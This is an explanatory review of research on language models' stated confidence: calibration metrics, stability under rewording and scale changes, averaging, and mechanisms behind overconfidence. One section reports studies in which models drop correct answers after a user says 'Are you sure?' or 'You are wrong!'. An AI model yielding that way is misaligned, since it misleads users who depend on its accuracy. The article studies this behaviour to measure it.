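# Language models' stated confidence: how stable it is, and whether intervals or abstaining make it more reliable

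## What a stated confidence is and how it is judged

A large language model, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities that its network computes. It writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so a reader who cannot check an answer has little evidence of whether it is correct. The reader can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, and the probability that the model writes in its reply is its stated confidence. For example, a model that has named Canberra as the capital of Australia can add that it is 90% sure.

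How much anyone should rely on a model's stated confidence depends on what happens to it under fairly ordinary conditions. The user may reword the question, ask it twice, let the model give a lower and an upper probability, or let it decline to answer. "Reliable" has several meanings here, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four ways of getting a confidence

The most direct way to get a stated confidence is to ask for it together with the answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared this with asking for the answer first and then, in a second prompt, how likely it is to be right. When GPT-3.5 gave one guess per question, the two-prompt method produced less well-calibrated confidence on all three of their question sets. Confidence is well calibrated if, roughly, answers given 70% are right about 70% of the time. In *Can LLMs Express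 Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) moved the second question into a separate chat, reasoning that people find mistakes more easily in other people's answers than in their own.

A third method measures confidence from the model's token probabilities instead of a written number. A model produces text in pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question along with the model's own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). This avoids using the token probability of the answer itself, which is hard to interpret because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer and split the probability between them.

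Outsiders often lack access to a model's token probabilities. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, noted that in November 2023 neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 exposed them. Researchers working with closed models therefore had good reason to ask the models to state their confidence.

The last method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and count how often the repeated answers match the original one. If seven of ten match, the agreement is 70%. This method requires only the model's answers, but it takes many times the computation, and a model can make the same mistake ten times. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also covers methods that read the network's internal activity, which also require access to the model.

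### Where the practice came from

The early work, from 2022 to 2023, studied models that newer ones have long since surpassed. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions, using its own success rate on each type of question as the training label. They then tested it on unfamiliar types. On questions with several correct answers, the written confidences had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), compared with 37.4 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the written confidences did about as well as giving the same number for every question (15.5 against 15.3), and the token probability did better than both, at 10.4.

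Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. It was reasonably calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, but tended to be near 50% without them.

In 2023, researchers began asking chat models with no special training to state their confidence. Tian and colleagues found that the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude often had about half the calibration error of the models' answer probabilities, which the researchers had to estimate by sampling ten answers. Xiong and colleagues had less encouraging results. Stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and well above the models' accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of their questions.

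By 2025 the literature had grown to at least 53 papers, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). The early finding that models are generally overconfident now needs qualifying. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash are well calibrated on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic), which it counts among the simpler tasks. Smaller open models seem to have changed less. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three of them answered mathematics problems and stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of replies, even though many of the answers were wrong.

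### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence *p*, a share *p* is right, for every value of *p*. No test contains enough answers at each exact value, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

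ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where bin *b* holds n_b of the N answers.

If a model gives ten answers, states 80% confidence for each, and gets six right, all ten fall into one bin. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 20 points, so the ECE is 0.20. The Brier score is the average of (c − z)² over all answers, where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Here each right answer contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.8² = 0.64, which gives a total of 2.80 and a score of 0.28. If the model had stated 60% for every answer, the ECE would be 0 and the Brier score 0.24.

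If an answer is right with probability p and the model states c, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. As Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, trivial reports can also bring it to zero. Stating 60% for all ten answers is an example.

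That report is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, but it doesn't help someone who has time to check only four of them choose which four. It lacks discrimination, which is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares four reports on the same ten answers. In the last two reports, all five answers in the first group are right, and one of the five in the second group is right.

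| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% for the first five, 20% for the rest | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 95% for the first five, 90% for the rest | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

The report in the last row has the worst calibration and Brier score of the four, but its ranking is as good as the best one's. Anyone who knew the pattern could read "95%" as "almost certainly right" and "90%" as "probably wrong".

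Researchers make such a translation by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on a separate set of questions with known answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this cut the ECE of four models' stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Their AUROC was 0.53–0.60 before the rescaling, and no rescaling that keeps the order of the answers can raise it. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than a low AUROC, at least where suitable questions are available to fit the curve.

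The Brier score combines the two properties. A decomposition from weather forecasting, which Murphy published in 1973, separates them. The score equals the calibration error (in squared form), minus a term called resolution, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied this decomposition to small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. On 842 questions, stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Once converted to a common scale, the stated confidence figures stayed close to the overall success rate of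 28%, which kept their calibration error low but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Agreement does not always rank answers better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried three of the methods on 99 trivia questions and found roughly the opposite. For DeepSeek Flash, the number written with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of 0.029. The number written afterwards ranked answers nearly as well (0.920) but was much too low on average, with an ECE of 0.133. The paper calls this second number P(True), although it is written out and is not a token probability. Agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of only 0.765 but a middling ECE of 0.064. In four of the model's nine errors, all three further answers repeated the original mistake. Agreement had the same weakness for Claude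 Sonnet 5, while that model's later number ranked answers slightly better than its first. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so small differences between these figures mean little.

ECE depends on the binning. For example, a method that Ghosh and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten. Mistakes in the answer key can also distort any of these scores, because a right answer that the key marks as wrong looks like overconfidence. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

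### Stability

Stability is how little a stated confidence changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the request, the scale, or the random seed used for sampling. None of the scores above measures stability, because each uses only one stated confidence per answer.

Xia and colleagues divide stability in the broad sense into two properties. They call a method robust if different but equivalent prompts give the same confidence, within a tolerance ε, for the same answer. They call it stable if differently worded answers with the same meaning receive the same confidence under one prompt. Their score is one minus the standard deviation of the confidences, averaged over questions, so a method whose confidence never varies scores 1. Neither property depends on whether the answer is right, so both can be computed without an answer key.

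A model that always states 95% is thus perfectly stable but uninformative. Its AUROC is 0.5, and it is calibrated only if it happens to be right 95% of the time; on the ten answers above, its gap would be 35 points. An unstable model can still be informative. If its confidence varies from one occasion to the next, but stays between 60% and 100% on right answers and between 0% and 40% on wrong ones, it ranks every right answer above every wrong one each time.

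Xia and colleagues add a third property, sensitivity, to catch the first kind of failure. It requires answers that differ in meaning to receive different confidences. They simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A simulated reporter that always gave 50% had an ECE of 0.00, a stability of 1.00, an AUROC of 0.50 and a sensitivity of 0.00. A second gave each question's true chance of success, regardless of which answer it was rating. Its AUROC was 0.83, but its sensitivity was still zero. A reporter can therefore discriminate well across many questions by recognising which ones are hard, even if it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

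Real models can state confidence that is stable but poorly calibrated. In the same study, stated confidence on PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure facts, averaged 0.98 on both robustness and stability across eleven models, with an ECE of 0.61. Other experiments have found stated confidence to be much less steady, and the result depends a good deal on what the experimenter varies.

### Three kinds of self-reference

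People describe at least three different kinds of question as asking a model about itself. One is "How likely is it that your answer, Canberra, is correct?" This refers to the model's own output but is about geography, so any other model or person could assess the same claim. Kadavath and colleagues make this point about P(True), noting that the answer's validity is an external fact even though the model proposed it.

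A self-assessment is a model's statement about its own abilities, behaviour or state, such as its reply to "Can you answer questions about Australian geography?" The correct reply differs from one model to another. Kadavath and colleagues studied a version that they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled thirty answers to each question and trained the model to predict, without seeing any proposed answer, how likely it was to answer correctly. To test whether the model had merely learned how hard a question is for anyone, they compared two models of similar ability but different training data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, so some of the knowledge was specific to the model.

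The correct answer to a circular question depends on the answer given. For example, a model might be asked for the probability that the number it is about to state will be below 50%. If it states 30%, the claim is true, so it should have stated 100%. If it states 70%, the claim is false, so it should have stated 0%. No number is correct, so better knowledge of geography or of the model would not help.

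### A number, an interval or no answer

A single number, such as 70%, is the most common form of report and the easiest to score. It can suggest more precision than there is, because people often use round numbers as approximations, as Ulmer and colleagues note. A probability interval gives a lower and an upper probability for one claim, say 60% to 80%, which allows for doubt about the probability itself but rules out less. (It differs from a range for an unknown quantity, such as "between 300 and 400 kilometres", whose ends are distances.) Abstention means giving no answer. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Under that rule, answering gains points on average only if the probability of being right exceeds two thirds, so a pass from a model that followed the rule would show only that its estimate of that probability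 was two thirds or less.

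## Whether the same answer gets the same confidence twice

People who rely on stated confidence often compare it with a cut-off. For example, a company might publish every answer that gets at least 0.8 and send the rest to a human checker. Suppose it asks a model how confident it is in one answer, "Canberra", using five different wordings, and gets 0.72, 0.78, 0.81, 0.85 and 0.90. The company would publish the answer under three of the wordings and send it to the checker under the other two, even though the answer is the same.

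How often the same answer gets the same confidence depends on what changes between requests. An experimenter can repeat the request exactly, reword it, change the confidence scale, ask for the chance that the answer is wrong, reword the answer, or have a user express doubt. If the answer changes, a different confidence may well be appropriate, so the most informative experiments keep the answer fixed.

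### Repeating the request exactly

Because a model picks its words partly at random, it can state a confidence of 85 once and 90 the next time for the same answer. Stated confidence is stable if the numbers are the same, or so close that the difference would not change any decision. Researchers can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time.

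*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a set of tests of how models report confidence, found that Opus and Gemma returned identical text in 40 repeats. On services whose output varied, 120 repeats gave a correlation of 0.929 between runs. That is high, but it would be the same if every number in one run were ten points lower. Identical output is also weak evidence of wider stability, since a program that always returns the same text for the same input may return something quite different when one word of the input changes.

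Variation between repeats matters for the other experiments too. If repeating the same request gives confidence numbers three points apart, a five-point gap between two wordings is not all due to the wording.

### Rewording the request

A model should state the same confidence in an answer when the request for it is reworded. Meyer and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, whose sizes they do not give. Each model answered 100 TriviaQA questions, one of which the researchers dropped because its answer is disputed. They then kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in three ways. In the original request, they asked how likely the answer was to be true. In a paraphrase, they asked for the probability that it was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a reversed request, they asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted the result from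 one. The table shows how much the paraphrase and the reversed request changed the stated confidence.

| Model | New request | Average change | Answers that moved by 0.2 or more | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9 of 99 | 9 of 99 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
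| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 7 of 99 | 6 of 99 |

At a cut-off of 0.8, between 4% and 9% of answers would have got a different verdict. The evidence that the wording caused this is firmer for DeepSeek, which ran at temperature zero, than for Claude Sonnet 5, whose interface did not accept a temperature setting. Some of Claude Sonnet 5's changes may be ordinary variation between repeats. The percentages are rough because there were only 99 questions. Nine answers crossing the cut-off are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%, and four with about 2% to 10%, so it is unclear whether the paraphrase or the reversed request changes the stated confidence more.

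The new requests also changed how well the confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, but in no consistent direction. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944. Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with the paraphrase and to 0.909 with the reversed request. These differences are weak evidence because each model made only eight or nine errors, and moving a single wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.11 or more.

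Marking errors also distort AUROC, possibly by as much. Until the researchers corrected it, automatic marking against TriviaQA's answer key counted four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Claude Sonnet 5's as wrong. One entry in the key, for example, listed Jimmy Connors as having won ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Marking errors don't affect the changes and crossings in the table, because these compare the model's numbers only with each other.

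Xia and colleagues' results look much more stable, partly because they made a milder change. They varied the instruction to answer (for instance, "answer the question" or "provide an answer to the question"), whereas Meyer and colleagues changed the confidence request itself. Xia and colleagues tried ten wordings on eleven models: GPT-4o and models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with known sizes from 7 to 123 billion parameters. Stated confidence scored 0.99 for robustness on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.98 on PopQA.

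The two sets of results also differ less than they appear to. The robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation, and the standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them. Average changes of 0.043 to 0.084 would therefore score about 0.96 to 0.98. The five Canberra numbers fall on both sides of the cut-off, yet their standard deviation is 0.06, so they would score 0.94. A score above 0.95 is therefore possible even when a fair number of verdicts change.

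Rewording the original question can change the answer as well as the confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten small models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, on four wordings of the same tasks. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst wording was 3 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-3B, 50 for Mistral-7B and 92 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Model size did not reliably predict this gap on any of the five benchmarks. These figures measure how stable the answers are, and if an answer changes, it would be reasonable for the stated confidence to change too.

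### Changing the scale

A model that states a confidence of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 should state 80 on a percentage scale and 16 on a scale from 0 to 20. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five of their models to state confidence as a decimal in one run and as a percentage in another. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, every model was far too confident on both scales. The table gives the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

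| Model | Gap with a decimal | Gap with a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 points | 77 points |
| Mistral-7B | 71 points | 70 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67 points | 65 points |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61 points | 70 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 points | 32 points |

Average stated confidence moved by less than ten points for every model except Llama-3.2-3B. That model's percentage figure comes from only one wording of the exam questions, because the others produced too few readable numbers. These averages cover hundreds of answers, so the confidence stated for individual answers may have moved more.

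Sometimes the model gave no readable confidence, which also changes the verdict for a company that uses an automatic cut-off. When asked for its confidence as a decimal, Mistral-7B gave a readable one in only 0.2% of replies with one wording of the film review task, compared with at least 94% with the other three wordings. Asking for a percentage instead raised the 0.2% to 32%. The researchers allowed only eight tokens per reply, so some replies may have been cut off before reaching a number.

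Ghosh and colleagues compared formats that differ more. They asked five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing to answer or pass. They decided in advance to treat rank correlations of at least 0.60 as evidence that the formats measured the same thing. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the label, 0.247 between the label and the decision, and −0.069 between the number and the decision.

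The figure of 0.126 is probably low in large part because stated confidence varied so little, which limits any correlation. In 13,121 of 15,000 replies, it was 90 or higher. But the lack of variation doesn't explain why the models' stated confidence conflicted with their decisions. On 26.8% of the questions where a model stated at least 90, it also passed, although the scoring rule made passing worthwhile only if its chance of being right was below two thirds. All five models are small and come from one family, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

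Larger models' stated confidence also follows patterns that depend on the scale. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick for confidence on several scales, including 0 to 10, 0 to 100 and 60 to 100. The bottom of each scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty. On the scale from 0 to 100, both models' numbers clustered at round values, and the pattern changed on coarser and shifted scales. If a model wrote 95 out of habit on both the 0–100 and 60–100 scales, it would be stating 95% confidence on the first but (95 − 60)/40, or 87.5%, on the second.

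### Asking for the chance of being wrong

A model that gives the answer "Canberra" an 80% chance of being right should give it a 20% chance of being wrong. Asking for the chance of being wrong can expose a habit that an ordinary paraphrase would miss. A model that tended to write 90 whatever the question would give a 90% chance of both, so reversing the request would turn a confidence of 0.9 into 0.1. Meyer and colleagues measured only small average changes in DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which rules out any such general habit in those models, although confidence in a few individual answers changed a lot. The same seems to hold for words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the numbers models gave to opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" came closer to adding up to 100 than people's did.

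A stricter test is to ask a model how confident it is in each of several competing answers. Only one city can be the capital of Australia, so the model's probabilities for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne should add up to no more than 100%. According to earlier research reviewed in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the confidences that models list for several candidates often add up to more than 100%.

### Rewording the answer

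If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are equally likely to be right, so they should get the same confidence, while "Sydney" should normally get a different one. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and had GPT-4o group them by meaning. They measured how stable the confidence was within the largest group. Their sensitivity score measures how much more confidence differs between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest group.

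Stated confidence scored 1.00 for stability on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA, but only 0.03 and 0.07 for sensitivity. On PopQA, replacing an answer with a different one changed stated confidence only about seven points more than rewording the answer did. P(True) was slightly less stable (0.97 and 0.94) but much more sensitive (0.18 and 0.25). Stated confidence seems to have held steady across rewordings largely because it depended little on which answer was being rated. P(IK), which does not depend on the answer, scored 1.00 for stability and 0.00 for sensitivity on both sets.

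Larger models did slightly better on these measures, though not consistently. The questions were all factual and in English, and GPT-4o's grouping may contain mistakes.

Another test of stability keeps the answer's wording the same but changes who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared prompts in which the answer appeared in the model's own earlier reply with prompts in which the user supplied it. An answer is no more likely to be right because the model proposed it, so a stable confidence report would be the same in both cases. The paper concludes that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own.

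### Pressure from the user

A model's confidence should change when a user's reply contains evidence. "Are you sure?" contains almost none. "You are wrong!" is some evidence if the user is likely to know the answer, but it gives no reason and no alternative, so a model that can check its work should usually keep a correct answer.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested both replies on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose sizes are unpublished, and Llama-4-Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters. They gave each reply in a separate conversation, after the same first answer.

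| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after the mild question and less than a quarter after the flat contradiction. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7% after the question and 71% after the contradiction. If both reactions depended on a single underlying level of confidence, both models should have lost more right answers after the stronger challenge. The challenges also led to some corrections, but never more than 18 for any model.

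Saadat and Nemzer asked for confidence only once, in a conversation without a challenge, so their experiment shows how much the answers changed but not how much the confidence did. Their confidence score adds the stated number (from 1 to 100) when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. This is not a proper scoring rule, because a model that is more likely than not to be right gets its highest expected score by stating 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13,795, which the researchers took as a sign of good calibration. It would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 for all of its 169 right and 31 wrong answers, so its score is no evidence that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

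Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tracked models' confidence under repeated pressure to change their answers. They asked six models 1,236 yes/no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four rounds. GPT-4o-mini kept its answer on 72% of questions on average. Llama 3.2-3B did so on only 3.5%, and usually changed its answer in the first round. Small size doesn't fully explain the weakness, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 kept its answer on 49% of questions and the 72-billion-parameter version on 33%. The other two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3-70B, kept theirs on about a fifth. The study included no frontier models.

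In some runs, the researchers also asked for a confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Where the answer eventually changed, confidence started at 4.2 on average and fell round by round beforehand, so falling confidence may be an early sign of a change. But asking for confidence lowered resistance to changing the answer in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, by an average of 19 points for GPT-4o-mini, while Mistral 7B became much more resistant on general facts. Tracking confidence by repeatedly asking for it may therefore affect whether the answer changes.

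The effect may be narrower in ordinary dialogue. *Not One Belief* (2026) had users re-ask a question, agree with the answer or contradict it, and found that stated confidence changed mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the number of turns rather than the evidence. P(True) changed mainly when the user proposed a wrong alternative, and barely when the user re-asked or agreed. Users can also apply pressure before the model answers, which *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests with praise and criticism.

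### Newer models

There is less evidence on recent large models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models judge whether a text was faithful to its source. The verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence better than those of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't show whether the models would state the same confidence if asked again.

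GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence may be stable merely because it is almost always high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that the model gave almost all of its answers a confidence of 90 or more. In the ordinary version of the task, 123 answers in that band had an average confidence of 98.5, and 83% were right. When the researchers buried the evidence, 118 answers in the band averaged 98.4, and 81% were right. Rewording the request could shift such scores by several points without moving many of them below a cut-off of 80. Claude Fable 5's scores covered more of the scale, which makes a cut-off more useful but also leaves more room for rewording to affect which answers pass. Meyer and colleagues did not reword the request for either model.

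### What averaging over wordings can and cannot repair

An obvious response to unstable numbers is to ask in several wordings and take the mean. For a single answer, let c₁ to cₙ be the confidences from n wordings, c̄ their mean, and z the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Then

average of (cᵢ − z)² = (c̄ − z)² + average of (cᵢ − c̄)²

The left side is the expected Brier score when one wording is picked at random. The first term on the right is the score of the mean, and the second is the variance among the wordings. Averaging therefore lowers the expected score by exactly the variance. For the five Canberra numbers, that is 0.0037, a small gain compared with the score of the mean, which is 0.035 if the answer is right and 0.66 if it is wrong.

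Averaging across wordings doesn't remove errors that the wordings share. Gemma-3-4B's confidence was 78 points too high when stated as a decimal and 77 points too high when stated as a percentage, so the average of the two would be just as bad. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to accuracy can correct a shared bias, given enough questions with known answers. But if a model states the same confidence in Sydney as in Canberra as Australia's capital under every wording, neither averaging nor a fitted curve can distinguish the wrong answer from the right one.

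The mean also depends on which wordings are included. Dropping the one that gave 0.90 lowers the Canberra mean from 0.812 to 0.79, which changes the verdict. If the five wordings are a random sample of all the reasonable ones, the mean's standard error is about 0.03, more than twice the mean's distance from the cut-off. Reducing the standard error to half that distance would take about 130 wordings.

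Averaging different kinds of signal does not reliably help. When Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement, DeepSeek's Brier score improved from 0.042 to 0.040, while Claude Sonnet 5's worsened from 0.049 to 0.069. With so few errors, both changes could be due to chance.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) proposes a different fix, for cases where a model's confidences in competing answers add up to more than 1. The model suggests alternatives to its answer and states a confidence in each, and the method divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. If the model answers Canberra with confidence 0.9 and gives Sydney 0.6 and Melbourne 0.3, the total is 1.8 and Canberra's adjusted confidence is 0.5. This can correct a model that gives high confidence to every suggested answer, which averaging over wordings cannot do.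 It works less well if the right answer is missing from the list, because the adjusted confidences still add up to 1.

The company with the cut-off could also publish only the answers that reach 0.8 in all five wordings. Canberra would then go to the checker. This protects against a lucky choice of wording, but it takes five requests per answer and gives the checker more work. A false answer that gets 0.95 every time would still be published.

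## Where the reported number comes from, and whether training steadies it

When a model answers "Canberra" and then writes "90%", the number could come from either of two processes. On the readout account, the network estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the model writes down that estimate. On the imitation account, the model writes what people tend to write there, often a high, round number, regardless of how likely the answer is to be right.

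On the readout account, rewording the request should barely change the number, because the underlying estimate stays the same. Replacing "Canberra" with a less likely answer should lower the number. On the imitation account, the number may stay the same when the answer changes, but should change with the prompt's tone, scale or example numbers. A model that writes 95 out of habit would also give a stable number under most rewordings, so stability alone doesn't favour either account.

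The evidence for the imitation account is mixed so far. As the account predicts, stated confidence often clusters at round values and barely depends on which answer the model is rating. But DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence did well at ranking right trivia answers above wrong ones, which a fixed habit could not do.

### Whether confidence affects what a model does next

If a model computes an estimate of how likely it is to be right, its later choices may depend on that estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in four steps on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers took difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and converted them to multiple choice with four options.

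In the first step, each model answered 1,000 questions and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. In another prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

In the second step, the researchers asked the same questions again with a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. When the token probability from the first step was ten points higher, GPT-4o was about 12 points less likely to abstain. This probability had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty or any other feature the researchers tried.

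In the third step, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity using a technique called activation steering. They took 25 questions on which Gemma gave its answer a much higher probability than the option to abstain, and 25 on which the margin was small. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two groups, then added it to or subtracted it from the activity on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 7.0% with the strongest steering towards confidence and 66.5% with the strongest steering away from it.

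This is good evidence that the pattern controls abstention, but it's less clear that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by the margin between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the pattern may partly encode a preference for or against abstaining. Adding the pattern would then reduce abstention even if the model's estimate of being right stayed the same. The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it measures that shift partly by the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome the shift is meant to explain.

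In the fourth step, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and less on questions where its token probability had been high. But it followed the threshold loosely. With a confidence of 80% and a threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the instruction called for an answer. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. The wording of the instruction can therefore affect whether a model acts on its confidence.

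The evidence about stated confidence is only correlational, because the steering experiment measured confidence by token probability. In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token probability, and the two confidence measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, internal activity just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence, so the number is not purely a habit and seems to draw on something the network computes before answering. However, the same activity was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.59.

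### The components that inflate the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then state a confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one in the conversation and compared the network's activity in the two versions.

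They measured the pull towards high numbers by taking the network's scores for possible next tokens and subtracting the average for six low numbers (0 to 30) from the average for six high ones (70 to 99). They then selected the wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply reduced this gap, and estimated how much each component of the network contributed to the reduction.

A few components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the gap. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components were the same on all three question sets, although the sets covered different material. On the one set where the researchers checked, only three of the ten were also among the ten most important for producing the answer. This suggests a general tendency to write high numbers that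 is largely separate from recalling facts.

In another check, the researchers varied the replacement answer. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" to the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", and they replaced this with "politician" (the right answer), "political leader" (also right), "priest" (wrong but plausible) or "board game" (absurd). Across many questions, these four kinds of replacement reduced the gap by 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7 respectively. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence is in the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is true.

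The readout account can explain part of this result. A model that chose "architect" presumably rated every other occupation as less likely, so its confidence should fall even when the replacement is correct. But its confidence should fall much further for "board game" than for "politician", and the two drops were nearly the same.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the search on Qwen with three other wordings of the confidence request, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?" Six to eight of the original ten components stayed in the top ten. The average reduction in the gap ranged from 3.4 to 10.6, compared with 7.1 for the original wording. The wording therefore affected how strongly the mechanism acted more than which components were involved.

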